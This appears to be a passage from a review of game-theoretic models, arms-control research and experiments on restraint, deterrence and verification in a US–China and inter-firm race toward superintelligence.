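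Hendrycks and his co-authors think the standoff will need some maintenance to stay safe. They want rivals to discuss which projects would provoke a response, agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild ones, and build data centres away from cities. They also propose AI-assisted inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

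MAIM requires each state to know roughly how far its rival has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that states will know this. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work goes on in many laboratories at once. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft.

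The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real bid until it was too late. Arnold fears that each side, knowing the other might attack by mistake, would want to strike first. Fearon doubts that this reasoning alone starts many wars. He finds that European leaders did not think this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overrated the advantage of striking first. But he agrees that such an advantage leaves fewer bargains that both sides can trust.

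Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They also think there would be time to respond under most projections, in which going from automated AI research to superintelligence takes months or years. Arnold had in mind a jump that might take days or even minutes.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But deterrence still depends on states recognising a rival's bid for dominance in time, and they themselves write that escalation among rational states is unavoidable without cooperative measures. They describe the present situation as unstructured preemption and their proposals are meant to make it more stable, which is a more modest claim than that threats of sabotage already keep the peace.

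### Deciding when to act

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that even with good intelligence, a state would not know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates acceptable AI progress from a mortal threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that each side would study the other's projects with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

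Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM's threshold is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. If talks fail to make the limits clear, mild sabotage can serve as a warning before severe sabotage.

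The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because automated research is harder to identify. Everyone would notice a power grid failure, and only the response would be uncertain. But AI can gradually take over a laboratory's work without outsiders seeing when the last human steps disappear. An early act of sabotage could also look like a bid to win the race when it was meant as a warning.

The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat is credible or that it would deter anyone. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development more fragile than that, because it depends on very large data centres and a narrow supply chain. The RAND researchers also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as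 well try. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but say it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

### Whether deterrence helps or hinders sharing

In the two-period example, a lasting ability to sabotage could replace a guaranteed share. If the declining state could still disable its rival's AI in the second period, the rising state would have to keep offering it enough to prevent that, and an offer of 0.30 or more would make peace possible. But this works only while the rival's project stays vulnerable. The declining state has a reason to attack first if it expects its rival to soon protect its data centres or complete a superintelligence that can defend itself.

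For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and defend those projects so that they are hard to destroy. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because neither could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict through resilience.

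Both positions have some merit. Protection that is already in place makes an attack less worthwhile, but a state that is still building it gives its rival a reason to attack before it is finished. Protection may also complicate shared management, because hidden or dispersed data centres are harder to inspect.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can lead to cooperation. They expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless each can detect and stop violations, and they think fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that if a state is threatened with action for breaking agreed safety standards, it knows how to avoid that action. He thinks a preemptive strike is more likely when no such standards exist. He would start with milder penalties, such as cutting off chip exports or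 disabling chips remotely.

On this view, threats and shared stewardship support each other when the threats enforce a rule both sides have accepted. Without such a rule, threats encourage secrecy. Arnold expects rivals to respond with counterespionage and disinformation, which would make later inspections harder to arrange. Threats alone also give the weaker side no share of the benefits, so it still has reason to look for a way to escape them.

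A guaranteed share of the gains from AI can reassure a state that fears being dominated, but not one that fears its rival will lose control of the AI. That state needs some say over how its rival develops AI, or at least a way to monitor that development.

### How large a lead AI could give

Fearon, whose 1995 article did much to establish the theory, doubts that AI will shift power enough for it to apply. In his 2025 essay, he argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind. To overcome that protection, a rival would need to destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them. Such an attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse, and the weaker country could respond with decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States,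 yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race does not fall from 70% to 20% on the issues that matter most to it, so it has much less reason to start a preventive war. His argument is weaker for disputes over less vital territory, where AI could still help one side win. Nuclear powers that felt less secure might also build more weapons or adopt more dangerous ways of controlling them. He takes no position on the risk of losing control of AI.

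Hendrycks and Khoja believe that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They also answer two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. The narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models does not settle the question, because neither country has fully automated AI research yet.

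Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, and sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing, and new weapons would need factories, so a lead in AI could take years to become a lead in power. This would give a rival time to catch up or strike a bargain. But Powell describes a route to war that doesn't require the balance of power to shift. A state may attack because it expects deterring its rival forever to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

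Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Mueller warns that a state might attack because it wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage. In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign of such fear in either government. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

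The speed of development may therefore matter as much as the size of the lead. In Powell's model, a slower shift in power is less likely to cause war, which is a reason to slow development that does not depend on safety research. The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in the 2025 collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Powell's argument is about commitment and Kreps's is about hidden information, so a slower race could reduce the danger Powell describes but prolong the one Kreps describes, unless the rivals could also see what each other was doing.

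## Formal conditions under which mutual restraint holds

Rivals that play the prisoner's dilemma only once have no reason to hold back. But AI developers choose again with every model they train, so each can make its restraint depend on how the others have behaved. Whether this stops them from racing depends largely on how soon each would notice cheating and how much the cheater could gain in the meantime.

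### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rivals play the game repeatedly, with no last period. In each period a side gets *T* (temptation) if it races alone, *R* (reward) if both hold back and *P* (punishment) if both race. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use the payoffs from the earlier table (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1) to explain a strategy called the grim trigger, in which each side holds back until it finds that the other has raced, and then races forever.

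Let *d* be the weight a party gives to the next period compared with this one, and *q* the chance per period that its rival detects cheating. A party that cheats once gains *T* − *R* immediately. With probability *q* it then loses *R* − *P* in every later period, a loss worth *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint therefore holds if

*dq*/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 1. A patient party with *d* = 0.9 holds back if *q* is at least 0.11, while an impatient one with *d* = 0.6 holds back only if *q* is at least 0.67. If *d* is below 0.5, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because a party that cheats keeps what it gained before its rival responded.

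Making the mutual race more dangerous gives neither side a reason to stop in the one-off game. It does deter cheating in the repeated game, because there the race is the punishment for cheating. If *P* falls from 1 to 0.5, the impatient party needs a *q* of only 0.53.

The formula assumes that nobody accuses an honest party. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* criticises treating violations as either detected or not detected, when the evidence comes in degrees. Inspectors who act on weak evidence catch more cheats but also raise more false alarms. If a false alarm sets off the grim trigger in 5% of periods, the patient party needs a *q* of 0.21 instead of 0.11, because holding back no longer guarantees that the agreement will survive. The agreement would also last only 20 periods on average. A shorter punishment would reduce the damage from false alarms, but it would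 also deter cheating less.

Even when the condition holds, the rivals may race. If each expects the other to race in every period, neither gains by holding back alone.

### A race with a final prize

If both sides know which period is the last, the threat of future punishment cannot sustain restraint. Both would race in the last period, since neither could be punished afterward. They would then race in the period before it too, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this argument backward reasoning.

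Not knowing when a race to superintelligence would end helps sustain mutual restraint, but the chance that it will end soon makes the future count for less. If the race has a 30% chance of ending after each period, the patient party's *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and that party needs a *q* of 0.59.

Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could no longer be punished. Suppose a party that cheats undetected for one period wins for good and gets 5 in every period, while one caught in time gets 1 in every period. If *q* is the probability of being caught in time, mutual restraint, which gives 3 in every period, is at least as good as cheating only if 3 ≥ *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 0.5. This threshold is the same however patient the party is, because the prize would last as long as the punishment.

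Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models rivals that divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. In this model, a greater likelihood of meeting again makes the commitment problem worse.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes the danger of the technology itself, which the repeated game leaves out. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed *g*. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A constant hazard of 0.75, for example, means a 53% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

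A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *b*. When both firms pace, they advance together at speed *g*, exactly on the threshold. With a constant hazard, *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the model has three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
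| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, they prefer to race. The upper cutoff is the growth, (1 − *g*)*a*, that a leader loses by slowing down to the speed of safety when its rival will race regardless. Slowing down keeps the most advanced technology on the threshold for a while, so if the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the leader slows down even though its rival does not.

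In the lowest region, the firms face no dilemma, and an agreement to slow down would make them both worse off. But they count a disaster only as lost profit, and everyone else may lose far more. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about these wider losses would be easier to restrain. In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, and each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race.

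Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But research that makes the area above the threshold less dangerous can make pacing harder. If it reduces the hazard from 0.75 to 0.4 while *g* stays at 0.5, two firms that had been pacing without risk would now prefer to race, with a 33% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. Stafford and colleagues found this risk compensation in their model of shared safety research.

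Mutual restraint also depends on when the firms start it. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.75, two equal firms would rather keep racing if the pause had to last longer than about 0.085 units of time.

### When firms can hide their progress

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*. A developer that cheats can race for that long before its rival starts racing too, and it keeps its lead afterwards.

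Their Proposition 4 compares the value of cheating with the value of pacing, both measured relative to a firm's initial profit. In the example, pacing is worth 0.40. At a hazard of 0.75, cheating is worth 0.444 − 0.081 × exp(−2.25*L*), where *L* is the lag before the rival sees what the firm has done. Cheating is worth 0.364 with no lag and more as the lag grows, reaching 0.40 when *L* is about 0.27. Firms can therefore sustain pacing at any lag up to that length.

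| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth only slightly more than racing, so even a small head start is tempting. Firms that perceive less danger therefore need to observe each other more closely for restraint to hold.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model's unit of time has no specified length. If the unit were ten years, firms would discount future profits at 30% a year, and a lag of 0.27 would be about two years and eight months. If it were one year, the lag would be about three months, but firms would discount at an implausible 300% a year. Only the direction of the effect carries over to real firms. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an independent evaluator such as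 METR work inside the company.

### A response window that shrinks

A lag in responding to violations may be short enough when an agreement begins but too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continued, it would need 12 months to catch up, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to find out and restart.

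The time available to detect a breach shrinks even if neither country cheats. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months, so a secret advance becomes faster the later it begins. One year into the pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7 months. Detecting a breach after ten months would therefore be soon enough if the breach began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

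In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race. By the same calculation that gave 0.5 for the final prize above, the chance of detecting a breakout within the window must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%, to deter it. A shorter window requires more monitoring to keep the chance at 32%, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With the costs that Gan assumes, the pause can hold until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. Since the result depends on the growth of compute, limiting new chips as well as training should make a pause last longer.

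The threat to restart must also be credible. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do, and a country that discovers a breach does better to restart. If the chance when both advance were 60%, it would do better to stay paused and let its rival win. A higher risk of catastrophe therefore makes restraint more attractive but can make the threat to restart, which deters breaches, less credible.

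Gan assumed the payoffs rather than estimating them, and two features of the example limit what it can show. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, so the agreement depends on neither country wanting to cheat. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. A follower that overtook the leader during the pause would still reach the final level of capability second, because it would have no one left to copy and its own research is much slower.

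### Stopping first

Better detection helps in all the models discussed so far, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an exception. In this earlier model, a firm that stops development cannot restart, and the hazard ends only when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they both stop once the danger is high enough, because each knows that its rival will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that the stag hunt is easy to solve if one hunter moves first and the other can see it. The firms still stop too late, even judged by their own interests. If profits respond to progress as in the threshold model and the hazard rises over time, they stop when the hazard reaches *a*, although both would be better off stopping at *a* − *b*.

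If one firm stops racing and its rival is slow to learn of it, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. In one example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to the firms as racing forever, but racing forever is still an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. If the news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

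Suppose that each firm also fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, and that in the same example the chance of a rational rival is 8%. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival, two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.56, a firm does better by stopping first. Faster news can cause this problem when the chance of a rational rival is between roughly 7% and 12%, but not when it is higher.

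*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) also derived several "paradoxes of information" from a model of arms control. Faster detection therefore may not help at every step, although very fast detection does help in Fudenberg and Koh's example unless trust is extremely low.

### What else an inspector might see

Gan accounts for the money and staff that monitoring requires, but not for the secrets it exposes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out when exposing those secrets rules out an agreement.

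In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to be sure that it does not. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, perhaps by attacking. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was. The inspecting state would see a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without the agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both states would save the cost of arming.

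Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the years between the world wars. In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office was also responsible for his personal safety, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, which American officials took as evidence that it had something to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

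In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides devised narrower inspections and then signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

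These cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, and the evidence from Iraq includes recordings of Saddam's meetings. They show that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but not how often it is the deciding factor, because there are only three periods and the researchers selected them. Domestic politics may matter more than their article suggests. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), social unrest and changes of leadership can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty.

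The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild for things that are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart from civilian goods, and for sites that hold few other secrets. A data centre is large, but it holds valuable secrets, and outsiders cannot easily tell a forbidden training run from commercial work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology.

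The trade-off makes it harder to satisfy the other models. A short detection lag may require close inspection of work inside the laboratory, which could expose its secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, though American intelligence infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Better remote sensing would help, as satellites did in the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreement more easily with each other than with closed ones, but this would do little to help the United States and China agree.

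Their theory may still be too optimistic about AI, because it treats arming as a waste that both sides would like to avoid, whereas AI development also earns money. In the low-hazard region of the threshold model, two firms prefer to race even if each can see everything the other does.

### Two rational players and a known danger

Nearly all these results are for two players. With more, restraint can become much more fragile. In the earlier stag hunt, holding back was the better choice if the one rival was more than 33% likely to do the same. Suppose instead that there are five developers, and one racing is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. If they choose independently, holding back is the better choice only if each of the other four is at least 76% likely to do the same. The number of players matters less if they can all see each other and know that they are all rational. *Racing to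 Ruin* extends its result on stopping to any number of firms under those conditions.

Real developers may not be rational in the way the models require. A leader might keep racing out of pride or optimism, which the "crazy type" partly captures. Others might stop sooner than the models predict because they care about the people a disaster would harm, not just their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a state's security is harder to express as a flow of profit.

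The models also assume that both sides know the hazard. In the threshold example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.75. The optimistic firm expects to gain more from racing than from any lasting agreement to pace, so the threat of a race does not deter it. The worried firm then does better to race as well, even though it thinks both would be better off pacing. The firms must also agree on where the safety threshold is. If they both put it too high, they could keep to their agreement and still be in danger the whole time.

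## Experiments with people, expert games and language models

Experimenters pay people to play games like those in the formal models to find out what happens when the models' assumptions about knowledge and rationality fail. They can change one condition at a time and repeat the game with many groups, so they can tell what caused a change in behaviour. But the players are mostly students, with a few tens of dollars at stake. Experts who act out an AI crisis face more realistic choices, but the conditions vary from game to game. Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, but they may not behave as people would.

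### Promises, penalties and a threshold nobody can locate

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) concluded that groups can govern themselves without an outside enforcer. Political theorists often assume that people will break a tempting promise unless an outside authority enforces it. The experiment tested this with players who shared a common-pool resource. Some could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not penalise each other. Others could penalise each other but could not talk. A third set talked once and could then penalise each other in later rounds. The conclusion is encouraging for rival states, which have no outside enforcer. But the winner of an AI race might gain a lead that puts it beyond punishment, which users of a shared resource seldom do.

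Rivals over AI also don't know where the danger begins. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can pace themselves because both know the safety threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how people cooperate when nobody knows the threshold. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would each buy, but neither was binding.

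Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss reached the threshold. In each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten reached the threshold. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Twenty groups faced an uncertain threshold, and half of them also faced an uncertain loss. Sixteen of the 20 bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four also suffered it.

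The explanation is that an expensive chip is worth much less to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and every other student buys 15 chips. A student who skips the five expensive ones saves €5 but loses €15 in the resulting catastrophe. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1, but this reduction is worth only €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's own return. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would be better off if everyone bought. The known threshold had made the game a stag hunt, and uncertainty turned it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

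Students also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was uncertain. Of the students who knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, students pledged slightly more on average, but 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried narrower ranges, and the results fit this calculation:

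| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

These groups played only once, whereas real rivals can watch each other and may learn more about the danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six people play ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three groups in ten contributed at least $120.

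Other groups began with the same uncertainty and received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $84 to $156, four in ten groups contributed $120. When it narrowed the range to $108 to $132, seven in ten did. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance, but the more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it contributed $132, or $22 per player, which would have guaranteed their safety.

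Cooperation did not collapse completely in this experiment. Groups that never learned more about the threshold still contributed $101 on average. Hurlstone and colleagues estimate that purely self-interested players would have contributed about $11. They also describe an earlier study in which three rich and three poor players shared a known threshold. The players avoided catastrophe much more often when they could exchange pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up for what the poor could not afford. Unequal rivals may therefore gain more from talking than equal ones, if the richer side is willing to contribute more.

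Nobody can say within 10% how capable an AI system would have to be to escape its operators' control. An agreed cap on computing power would give developers a known limit, but exceeding it would not itself cause a disaster, so the parties would have to penalize violations. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise advise climate negotiators to build incentives into a treaty, such as trade restrictions against countries that stay out, instead of relying on fear of catastrophe.

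Doubts about the size of a catastrophe may be more harmful than their results suggest. Even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was more than the €6 a student could save by buying nothing. Someone who thinks that an AI catastrophe would do little damage, or will never happen, has no such reason to show restraint. The students' chips were also added together, so one student could make up for another's shortfall. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cautious developers cannot make up for a reckless leader.

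### Striking first

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, devised a game to test whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, used a version in which two players each have 500 yen and a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 400 yen and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep all their money. In the 2013 experiment, only one of 26 players pressed when the opponent had no button, but nearly half pressed when both had one. The players who attacked were therefore afraid of being attacked, since spite would have led them to press in either case. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), with 176 participants, reached the same conclusion.

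If both players are equally quick, a player gains by pressing only if the opponent is more than 40% likely to press. In Mifune and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of individuals pressed when they faced another individual. Their fear that the other player would press was therefore close to justified, even though the only danger came from the other player having the same fear.

Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play, since governments seldom leave such decisions to one person. After five minutes of discussion, groups facing other groups attacked about as often as individuals facing individuals. Groups facing an individual attacked about twice as often. They may have done so because they had more to lose, since the individual's strike would cost each of the three members 400 yen. The researchers had expected groups to provoke more attacks, so this explanation still needs to be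 tested separately.

These experiments support Arnold's worry about first strikes, but they are weaker evidence against Fearon's doubts about it, because the players could not negotiate or retaliate and an attack took a fraction of a second. A state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival's data centre, by contrast, has to expect a response.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added an arms race in *Arms Races and Conflict*. Their 228 students played in pairs, earning money in each of 12 rounds. In each round a player could buy one "rocket" for AU$1 and could pay AU$1.50 to strike, with a last chance to strike in a 13th round. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the victim's past earnings and 90% of their future ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both, and a player with fewer rockets who struck ruined only themselves. Attackers gained nothing directly, so in theory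 no one should have bought a rocket or used one.

| Condition | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and rockets are visible | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

Hiding the rockets made the pairs more peaceful because a player who could not see the other's rockets risked self-destruction by striking. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs fought. When the rockets were visible and neither player had a head start, one player pulled ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. The result fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose a weakness and invite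 an attack.

Small leads were more dangerous than large ones. When one player had a head start and there was no trade, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs stayed at least one and a half rockets apart. A player who is half a rocket behind can take the lead with a single purchase, so the leader has reason to strike at once, like the declining state in Powell's model.

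The trade condition is close to a test of shared stewardship. In each round the two players could divide AU$7 if they agreed how to split it, and a strike ended the trade for good. Peaceful pairs usually split the money equally, which gave each player AU$3.50 instead of the AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 they earned alone. That modest gain reduced strikes from 70% of pairs to 27%. It did not reduce spending on rockets, so players still armed themselves against their trading partners. Trade might also do less to restrain rivals over superintelligence. In the experiment, an attacker lost the trade and gained nothing, but a state that expects a decisive advantage may think it can take more than trade would give it.

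### An AI race in the laboratory

For the 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 338 people online and had them play in pairs as competing companies. Each round, a company moved forward one step if it chose Safe development, or one and a half if it chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

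The experimenters registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more caution when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who disliked risk in a separate test to choose Unsafe less often, but those people did not. The first result is striking because players stood to lose so many points by being reckless. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 points each at the 60% level and 7 at the 90% level, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe. Players still chose Unsafe frequently at every level.

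The rival's last choice mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The experimenters looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and warn that the patterns may not be causal.

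If the response to a rival's choice is real, visible restraint could spread just as visible recklessness could. Warnings about catastrophe would also do little by themselves to make developers careful, since the players hardly responded to the level of risk. However, the players could not talk or make agreements, as real developers can, and a setback hurt only the company that had it, whereas real developers share the danger of a loss of control.

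### Games played by experts

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

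A typical game had eight to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. AI companies arranged four of the games, and think tanks and charities arranged seven. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The players therefore knew more about AI than the public and were probably more worried about it, which should have made cooperation easier.

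Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that cooperation was hard and usually came only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Companies raced in most games. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own work. Governments mostly reacted late. When the two states negotiated near the end of a game, time pressure usually kept them from finding terms that satisfied both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how often things happened in words such as "usually" and do not count the agreements that held.

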